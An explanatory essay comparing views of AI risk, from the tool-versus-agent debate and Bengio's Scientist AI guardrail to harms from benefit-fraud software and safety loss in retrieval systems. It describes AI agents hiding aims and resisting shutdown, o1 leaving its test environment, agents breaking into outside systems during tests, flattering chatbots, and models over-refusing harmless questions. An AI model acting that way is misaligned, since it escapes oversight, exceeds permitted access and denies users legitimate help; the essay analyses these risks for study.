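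That failure happens only if the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A commenter in the 2012 discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* argued that a true tool would choose the answer and its presentation separately, so it would not look for the wording that makes a prediction come true. This argument holds for Google Maps but is weaker for chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. That training already adjusts their wording to affect readers, even though they take no other action.

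Karnofsky then tried to make his proposal more precise with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would calculate AIXI's best strategy and print it in a readable form, but would have no procedure for carrying it out. People would study the strategy, adjust the program until the strategy looked safe, and only then implement it by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts its future inputs with a huge collection of programs, and nobody knows what their internal workings represent, so printing the strategy would not make it readable. The internal numbers of today's neural networks present the same difficulty.

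He also disputed that software normally works by advising people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act by themselves. Programs that display suggestions are just the ones people notice. This undermines Karnofsky's prediction about what people would build, but not his claim that advisory software would be safer.

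### Bengio's case for intelligence without agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, leads the main modern attempt to build something like Karnofsky's tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worry mostly about humanity permanently losing control of AI, which they think could end in extinction. They argue that the danger comes from combining superhuman abilities with agency.

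The argument for this view starts from the fact that an agent cannot achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings. If it is weaker than the people around it, its best strategy may be to hide its aims. If it becomes stronger, it may be able to stop them from shutting it down. A system with no goals has no reason to do any of this, however intelligent it is.

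They treat agency as a matter of degree, as Chan and colleagues did with their four characteristics. Agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but completely paralysed, can be very intelligent and still have no affordances. Developers can make an AI less agentic by limiting its knowledge to one field, reducing the actions it can take or shortening its planning horizon.

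Bengio and colleagues agree with the capability camp that agents become more dangerous as their capability grows. They also accept that a sandboxed system has some affordances, since it can influence the people who read its output. A chatbot therefore has a little power to act. How much harm it can do through persuasion is a separate question.

### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 paper proposes *Scientist AI*, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen. Neither part pursues goals in the world.

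The design is meant to avoid two features of ordinary training that could give a model goals. Language models first learn to imitate human text, which includes examples of people lying, scheming and trying to survive. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which may teach them to influence people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out an alternative to each feature.

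To address the first problem, software would label most human text as a record of what somebody claimed, so that the model, called the Predictor, could learn from lies without learning to lie. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The training data would record that the company made the announcement, and the Predictor would separately estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

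For the second, the Predictor would learn only from a fixed collection of data, so training would never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. The 2026 paper calls this *consequence-invariance*. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its answers, but training would not favour versions whose answers led to particular effects.

A guardrail would decide whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer when

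log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) > α

where log-odds means the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α is a limit chosen in advance. Suppose that the harm has a 0.1% chance of happening if the system stays silent and a 1% chance if it answers. The difference is about 2.3, so a system with α set to 1 would withhold the answer. The same check could apply to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* describes one that proposes installing a software patch, with the Predictor estimating the benefits, harms and uncertainty before anything is installed.

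The paper also has a theorem about the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

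Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would require the Predictor to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and few possible Predictors would do so by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The safety of the design depends on both expectations, which are supported by argument rather than measurement. If an ordinary feature of training favoured dangerous Predictors, C could be large and the bound would be useless.

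The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, prompt injection, or the safety of agents that contain a Predictor. The paper acknowledges that a neural network might hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations.

The design also does not stop anyone from turning a Scientist AI into an agent. According to the 2025 paper, a user could ask it what to do to achieve a goal, take the action, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without the user. Scientist AI is intended to prevent a system from developing goals by accident, but its owners would still need security measures and laws to prevent people from adding goals on purpose.

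### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.

The main public result since then is the safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which the paper presents as a new mathematical framework. The argument remains theoretical. For example, the paper lists what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. This is a serious gap, because the honesty of the whole system depends on sorting an enormous amount of text correctly.

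BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments' C$300 million will pay for more researchers and for computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero will need a lot of both if it wants to supervise the best agents. Bengio told journalists at the launch that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so its developers would have to keep up with the largest companies. A Predictor that fell behind might still be useful for science, but it would be a weaker guardrail.

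### Autonomy as a design choice

Others in this camp would limit how much control people give to the existing kind of AI, without requiring a new kind. Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. Their scale starts with a model that only processes text and has no influence on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then also decides when to continue. Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should build systems at the top level, where the model writes and runs new code without human control.

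"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts that partly autonomous agents can be useful if people keep meaningful oversight. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems, which an automatic response would have left them no time to do.

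*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the agent that pays a plumber.

| Level | The user's role | Paying the plumber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and makes the decisions | The user asks for the amount due and pays it |
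| 2 | Collaborator: shares planning and work with the agent | The agent fills in the payment form, and the user edits and sends it |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice when the agent asks | The agent runs the task but asks which account to use |
| 4 | Approver: decides only on risky or specified steps | The agent does everything except confirm the payment |
| 5 | Observer: can watch and stop the agent | The agent pays, and the user sees a record |

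The same model could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice designers make separately from capability. They also propose certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

The levels describe who is supposed to decide, but they can't guarantee that the person decides carefully. A user who confirms two hundred payments a day may stop reading them, which in practice puts the agent close to level 5. A rule that requires approval should therefore limit how many approvals one person gives and reserve them for steps where a mistake would be serious.

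### Whether tools turn into agents

The main objection to this view is that tools won't remain tools. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the fullest version in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to their owners and because acting makes them more intelligent.

The economic argument for agents is that people usually want a result, and advice is only a way of getting it. For example, a self-driving car is worth more than directions to someone who would rather not drive. A person who approves each step also slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, if the person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast, or twice as fast when h is one half.

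As models improve, removing the person who approves their actions becomes more tempting. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a refund and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Removing the employee saves a tenth of the time. If a better model prepares the refund in 54 seconds, removing the employee makes the process more than twice as fast.

The employee may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Strong human players first used the computer to check their own moves for blunders, and later chose between moves it suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Once the system is better than its supervisor, some of the supervisor's corrections make the result worse.

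This argument is persuasive about what companies will want, but it doesn't imply that they will always get it. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to continue. The argument is weakest where mistakes are expensive, such as when paying for a house, because an extra minute matters little then.

Branwen also claims that agents will be better at answering questions. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, ask for missing data and decide how long to think about a hard problem. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that the human games didn't contain. Similarly, a robot arm almost never grips an object by moving randomly, so it has to try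 its best guess, see what happens and improve.

He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. An agent can always choose to only answer, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can perform better when other actions would help.

The proof doesn't cover safety, and many of Branwen's "actions" take place inside a computer. A program can choose its next training example without access to email, and AlphaGo needed only a simulated board. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a sandbox and then sell it without tools. The technical argument is therefore a reason to train models in agent-like ways, but developers don't have to give the finished product broad permissions.

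The history of language models is mixed evidence for Branwen's prediction. The models gained a great deal of general ability from predicting text in fixed collections, without acting on anything. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter judged both sides "fairly wrong" because single systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining extremely non-agentic. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning to improve models at long tasks, which fits the prediction better than the models of 2023 did.

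Trial-and-error training may also give a model goals that remain after its tools are removed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. If they are right, a model sold only to answer questions could still have learned to pursue goals, and it might pursue them through its answers. The o1 case is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because o1 already had tools and was using them to finish its assigned task.

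*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes another route, in which a planner looks for the best way to use everything its owner controls. The planner is itself one of the most useful of these things, so the best plan may be to let it act. It can reach this conclusion without any desire for power, but its owner would still have to agree and connect it to something it can act through.

### From chatbots to personal agents

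Companies moved quickly from tools to agents. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chatbot that only wrote text, and later gave it web search. In early 2025 it introduced deep research, which searches for many minutes and writes a report, and Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser. It combined the two in ChatGPT agent in July 2025. By 2026 companies were offering personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse.

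Search and deep research let a model send queries and read pages, but they still produced a document for somebody to read. Browser control was a much bigger step because it let the model submit a form or place an order. In Karnofsky's terms, OpenAI replaced "show the user A" with "carry out A" at this step.

The sequence is good evidence for Branwen's economic argument, because competing companies all judged that agents were worth building even though they knew about the risks. If Karnofsky expected tools to remain the normal form of AI, he was wrong. Bengio and colleagues also blame competition between companies and between countries for the move towards more autonomous systems.

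But it doesn't show that tools must become agents. At every step, engineers wrote software to turn a model's text into actions, and a company decided to release it. The companies could have stopped at search. Anthropic's Claude Security is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since it runs on a very capable model but leaves a person to review its suggestions. Companies built agents because they expected customers to want them, and a law that applied to every company could change that choice.

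The stronger claim, that tools can't stay tools, would need different evidence. The clearest would be a case where a system was permitted only to read and answer, but gained the means to act without anyone providing them. Cases in which agents exceeded their limits don't show this, because those systems could already run code or use other software. Evidence for the economic claim would come from fields where customers can choose freely between good agents and good question-answering products. If nearly all customers abandon the question-answering products, even for work where mistakes are serious, voluntary restraint by a few companies will not keep tools common.

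### What companies disclose about their agents

If risk depends on permissions and autonomy, buyers and regulators need to know how the finished agent behaves with its tools connected. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026), Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues examined what developers publish about 30 agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party testing for 23.

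Companies had published no internal test results for 25 of the agents, or five out of six, though some may have tested them without publishing the results. A customer who wanted to know how often one of those agents makes an unauthorised payment, or whether it stops when told to, would have had to run the tests or trust the seller.

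## The view that risk comes from use and scale

People who hold the use-and-scale view judge an AI system's risk first by who relies on it, for which decisions, and how many people those decisions affect. They accept that its abilities and permissions also matter. But they pay far more attention to a hospital's copy of a model than to a hobbyist's copy with the same tools, because patients depend on the hospital's copy and most of them can't check its work. They also think a crude program in a powerful government office can be more dangerous than the best model in a laboratory.

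The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is minor or harmless, since they compare it with electricity and the internet.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability with power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Power in this sense includes permissions, money, legal authority and anything else that lets somebody change things. A benefits officer with a pocket calculator has more power over a family's income than a model that proves new theorems on a disconnected computer.

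The distinction matters because people and organisations decide how much power to give a system. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay includes the prediction that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs, even when AI is very advanced.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) rejects this way of dividing the subject. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up very quickly. The paper compares the division to a joke paper that proves no machine can be larger than a human, since nobody can say whether a long thin snake is larger than a person. Such puzzles arise only in close cases, and a jumbo jet is plainly larger. The researchers expect some future AI to be just as obviously more intelligent than people.

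This is a good answer to the claim that "intelligence" is too vague to compare, but it doesn't settle whether greater intelligence brings power. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is most useful while people give systems their power, and less useful if a system can take power for itself.

### How far slow adoption limits harm

Narayanan and Kapoor describe several stages between a new ability and its effect on society. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Governments and companies therefore get many chances to intervene, even if the models improve very quickly.

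They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, how often and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

The same example shows that the barrier can disappear quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a switch that picked the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. A company can therefore remove some of the delay by changing a default setting, although it can't change a hospital's procedures that way.

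The two sides also read the evidence from medicine differently, and much of their disagreement is over what counts as use. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they did so largely without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

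Average use is probably the better guide for predicting economic change, but harm can come from a small share of users. If one doctor in fifty relied on a chatbot carelessly, the profession as a whole would look cautious, but many patients would still be at risk. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

Criminals are a bigger problem for the argument because they can adopt AI without a committee's approval or a new workflow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's cyber and biological risks might justify restricting what companies release. They answered that their case on misuse depends on whether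 attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society prepares, and that it never depended on slow adoption.

They call this preparation *resilience*, and they prefer it to keeping dangerous models out of circulation. For years, programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people. Both attackers and defenders could download these programs freely, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the programs to find and fix flaws in them. For biological weapons, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not a criminal used AI. They also think restrictions gain little time, since downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

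They admit that the earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also write that American policy on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience may be the better long-term policy, but these problems seriously weaken the case for relying on it now, because a plan to improve a hospital's defences doesn't protect the hospital until the improvements are made.

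### Why a model can't be judged without its setting

Two years before that exchange, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) made the more basic argument for looking at use. Suppose somebody asks a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline has moved and that the new schedule is behind a link. The email could be honest, but if the link leads to a page that steals passwords, it is *phishing*, an attempt to trick the reader into giving something away. The model has no access to that page, so it can't distinguish a criminal's request from a manager's. To refuse every phishing request of this kind, it would have to refuse to write ordinary business messages.

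The article applies this to biology, where most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary laboratory questions, and to propaganda, where a campaign can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The article concludes that most defences against misuse belong where the attack happens. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company can also review a customer's whole history, which reveals much more about intent than one request does.

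Safety engineers already assess systems for the conditions in which they will be used, such as particular roads, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns what a general model might do in any setting, such as explaining how to make a bomb.

The 2024 article allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. The argument is also mainly about misuse, and the authors think it applies less strongly to accidents and biased outputs. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but objects to any blanket rule, because some protections work best inside the model and others outside it.

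The reply is right, as the phishing example shows. Writing an email is harmless in nearly every setting, so refusing to do it blocks many legitimate uses and prevents little harm. Some abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers, are dangerous in a much larger share of settings. A company may not know every user's purpose, but it can decide who gets such an ability, as Anthropic does by vetting the users of Mythos 5.1.

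### A warning system that missed most cases

On this view, even a very simple system can be risky if it is widely used. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used system for patient records, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Mayo Clinic Platform, the original version was a form of logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability. Hospitals used it on tens of thousands of patients.

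Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on more than 27,600 patients. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that the model missed 67% of those who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who didn't. Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and hadn't adjusted the model to their own patients. The study is evidence that the model performed poorly, but it didn't count patients the model had injured.

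A better model solved only part of the problem. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* describes a 2026 study of the second version in several hospitals. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the new version gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 82% to 92% of the time. Yet only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, so staff still faced about three to seven false alarms for every real one. Sepsis is uncommon enough that even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms, and tired staff may start to ignore the alerts.

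Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis model as an example of why hospitals adopt complicated AI slowly. The same example is also evidence against relying on slow adoption for safety, because many hospitals adopted this simple model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a statistical model to decide which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications which features were associated with errors, and it gave each new application a risk score. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

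In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority judged this discriminatory and later fined the tax office. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials who received a high-scoring file knew the family had been flagged as suspicious but got no explanation of the score.

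Officials took the money from parents, under a very strict reading of the law. The model could not do this itself. If parents had paid slightly too little of their share of the childcare bill, or couldn't produce a document, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. For example, a hypothetical family that received €10,000 and had paid €100 too little might have to return all €10,000. The office also labelled some parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them the usual instalment plans.

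In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the next month. Its compensation programme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

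These figures measure the harm done by the whole process. Some families got into trouble without a high score, because a fraud team suspected their childminding agency and stopped payments to hundreds of its customers. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent families for review, but families with small mistakes would still have lost everything. The software contributed by selecting people for an extremely harsh procedure, which required very little capability.

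### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Software had a more direct part in the Australian case. Between 2015 and 2019 the government tried to find people who had received too much in welfare payments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the year. The program divided that figure by the number of fortnights:

estimated fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

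It then compared the result with what the person had reported. The method works only for someone who earns the same amount all year, and many people on welfare don't.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income during that time. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the program estimates that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The program then calculates that she was overpaid A$450 each fortnight, for a total debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

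Staff had previously looked into such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for records. Under the new scheme, the government sent people letters and expected them to prove that the estimate was wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the estimate could become a debt, and the government passed some debts to private collectors. Removing the manual work also allowed the volume to grow from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 letters a week, according to reports at the time.

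The Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method had no proper legal basis.

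Robodebt's calculation was primary-school arithmetic, and most people wouldn't call it AI, but it shows how the expected-harm formula can give a large result for a very weak system. *N* was enormous, and *p* was high because many people on benefits have irregular earnings. The scheme also raised *f*, the chance that nobody stops an error, by making the people with the least time and money responsible for correcting it. In an article on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, O'Reilly makes the same point about hiring. Employers used to unfairly reject women and minority applicants one at a time, which took effort, but software can do it in bulk.

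The capability camp can accept all of this. Its members worry most about catastrophes, which a benefits office could not cause with a simple calculation such as dividing by 26. The two scandals show that low capability doesn't prevent serious harm, but they don't show how bad the worst outcome from a highly capable system would be. They also don't show that the harm required an AI system, because officials with paper files could have applied the same unfair rules, though to fewer people.

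### How the EU sorts systems by use

The European Union's AI Act puts much of this view into law. Annex III lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including:

- choosing or evaluating job applicants and workers
- deciding whether a person is creditworthy
- deciding who gets public benefits, and reclaiming them
- certain kinds of police work, such as judging the reliability of evidence.

The law requires the makers of such systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. It exempts some minor tasks on the list, such as tidying up documents, but not systems that build profiles of people.

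A small model that ranks job applicants by five facts, after learning from a company's past hires, is high-risk under this list. A frontier model that helps a programmer fix a computer game is not, although it can solve far harder problems. (The compute threshold for general-purpose models, which follows the capability view, may still put other duties on its developer.)

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as toys. Older laws on privacy and discrimination apply in the meantime. In the Dutch case, those laws led to a fine only after years of harm.

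The Dutch model would be high-risk under the Act, since it learned from data and helped to decide whose benefits to check. Robodebt probably wouldn't be, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. A European government could therefore repeat the Australian calculation without the Act's duties for high-risk systems. This gap is strange if use and scale make a system dangerous. A law that followed that view consistently would cover any automated decision that could take away somebody's income.

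### Unknown purposes and accidents during testing

Rules based on use work best when people use a product for the purpose it was sold for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose at release. The Act partly addresses this by giving a company the duties of a maker if it turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, as an employer would by setting up a chatbot to rank job applicants. But regulators may never find out about a manager who pastes CVs into the same chatbot, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons.

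Anyone who writes a list of uses also has to anticipate how people will use the technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think is very hard. They note in their guide that AI companions, and the harm some chatbots do by flattering their users, took most observers by surprise. They also note that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, predicted the technology of the following years remarkably well but was mostly wrong about its social effects. This supports their view that we can't tell from a model's abilities how it will affect people. The difficulty of predicting uses is also a problem for the EU's list, which doesn't mention companions. Lawmakers can add new uses, but they usually do so after somebody has been hurt.

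Harm that occurs before deployment is harder for this view to explain. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered three real organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations. No customer was using the models for these attacks, so the incidents count against the claim that risks arise only at deployment.

Supporters can answer that these were ordinary failures of security and organisation. A test that could attack real companies had an outside connection it shouldn't have had. Engineers know how to isolate a network and check its settings, and a well-run laboratory would have done both without solving any deep problem about AI. This answer explains much of what happened, and it also fits the Dutch and Australian cases, where people made the worst decisions.

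But the answer changes the original claim by counting a test with access to the outside world as a kind of use. That is sensible, though it means that rules covering only finished products come too late. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions.

The answer also leaves out why the mistakes mattered. With a weak model, the same mistakes would probably have done no damage, which supports the capability camp's point that safeguards have to improve along with the models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without relying on its good intentions "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Two of the best-funded AI companies then failed to do it during their own tests. Better procedures may well fix this, and testing increasingly capable models for a long time without another escape would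 be good evidence that they have.

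## How systems that only retrieve and summarise go wrong

A system that only finds and summarises documents can't delete a file or send money, so people who judge risk by a system's power to act consider it one of the safer things to build from a language model. Companies often also expect retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to be safe because they choose the documents, and harmless documents ought to produce harmless answers.

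Experiments since 2025 have found two ways in which these systems fail. Some answer harmful requests that the same model refuses when it has no documents. Others give bad answers to ordinary questions because they repeat claims from an unreliable web page. (They can also leak private documents or follow instructions hidden in a page, which matters most once a system can act.)

### Harmful requests with documents attached

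An and colleagues asked eleven models, all now old, 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question both without documents and with five Wikipedia paragraphs, with instructions to use the paragraphs either alone or together with its own knowledge. Another model, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions by itself and to 9.2% when given documents. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of the test's 16 categories of harm without documents and all 16 with them. Eight of the eleven models became much less safe when given documents, and it made almost no difference whether the instruction allowed them to add their own knowledge.

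An and colleagues then checked whether harmful paragraphs caused the unsafe answers. They called a set of five paragraphs unsafe if two other models agreed that at least one of the paragraphs was unsafe. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from safe sets.

That figure is easy to misread, because nearly all the sets were safe to begin with. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time with a safe set and 31.5% of the time with an unsafe one. Its overall rate combines the two:

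0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe documents account for most of the total only because there were so many of them. An unsafe set was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer. Still, 7.9% is far above 0.3%, so using safe documents was not enough to keep this model's answers safe.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used a document for a purpose it wasn't written for. For example, one model used an article about why people deny climate change, and how to answer them, to write a misleading speech denying it. At other times the model added harmful material learned in training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

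A further test measured how often models ignore the instruction to use only the supplied documents. An and colleagues asked harmless factual questions but supplied five irrelevant paragraphs with each, so a model that followed the instruction should have answered none correctly. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B answered 21.1%. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, but it still gave unsafe answers when given safe documents. A company therefore can't assume that a model which sticks to its documents on ordinary questions will do so on harmful ones.

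An and colleagues suspect that the cause is safety training, which mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful questions asked without any documents. The model may treat a request to summarise five documents as an ordinary reading task. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Two models' rates of unsafe answers hardly changed when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 0.7% with safe ones, and it was also the best at answering harmless questions from documents. Gemma-7B looked safe because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of the harmless questions, often claiming that the paragraphs didn't contain an answer when they did. Claude's result matters more because it shows that a model can be good at RAG without losing its safeguards. Being large and commercial did not guarantee this, since GPT-4o's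 rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% with safe documents.

### When the model does its own searching

An and colleagues tested basic RAG, while Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested search agents in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025). The second study used four small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tested each model alone, then with access to Wikipedia, then with the web.

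The agents refused less often than the models alone. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% by itself, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the software that ran the search. On another set, it refused 96% by itself, 85% with Wikipedia, and 89% or 85% with the web. The web didn't always lower refusals more than Wikipedia did.

A fall in refusals can overstate the danger, because a system may answer a harmful request safely, for instance by explaining the law. Yu and colleagues also scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o-mini gained access to Wikipedia, its average score fell from 4.59 to 4.10 on the first set and from 4.93 to 4.76 on the second, but most answers still scored well.

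They also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, with the tendency to refuse removed. They claim in their summary that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval. The detailed results support this mainly for questions about social stereotypes. On harmful requests, the uncensored models generally refused least.

Telling an agent to consider ethics before searching and again before answering usually restored some of the refusals lost with retrieval, but rarely all of them. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to safety. Retrieval seems to make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests without making it produce harmful material in response to harmless ones.

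The paper's boldest claim is that the loss of safety is "largely independent" of what the system retrieves. It rests on experiments with one small model, LLaMA3.2-3B. A version that fetched a single document already refused much less than the model alone. Letting it search four times and fetch ten documents each time made it only slightly less safe. Safety also barely changed when Yu and colleagues improved the search, raising the share of relevant documents it found in a separate test from 16.8% to 49.7%.

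These experiments varied how much the agent retrieved and how well it searched. They didn't compare documents that contained the harmful answer with documents that lacked it, and a company would need that comparison to decide what to put in its collection.

### Which documents do the damage

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) compared each model's answers to harmful questions with no documents and with three different kinds of documents. They wrote questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, and used 346 of these questions. They also chose the documents themselves, so that a system would not look safe just because its search engine missed the dangerous article.

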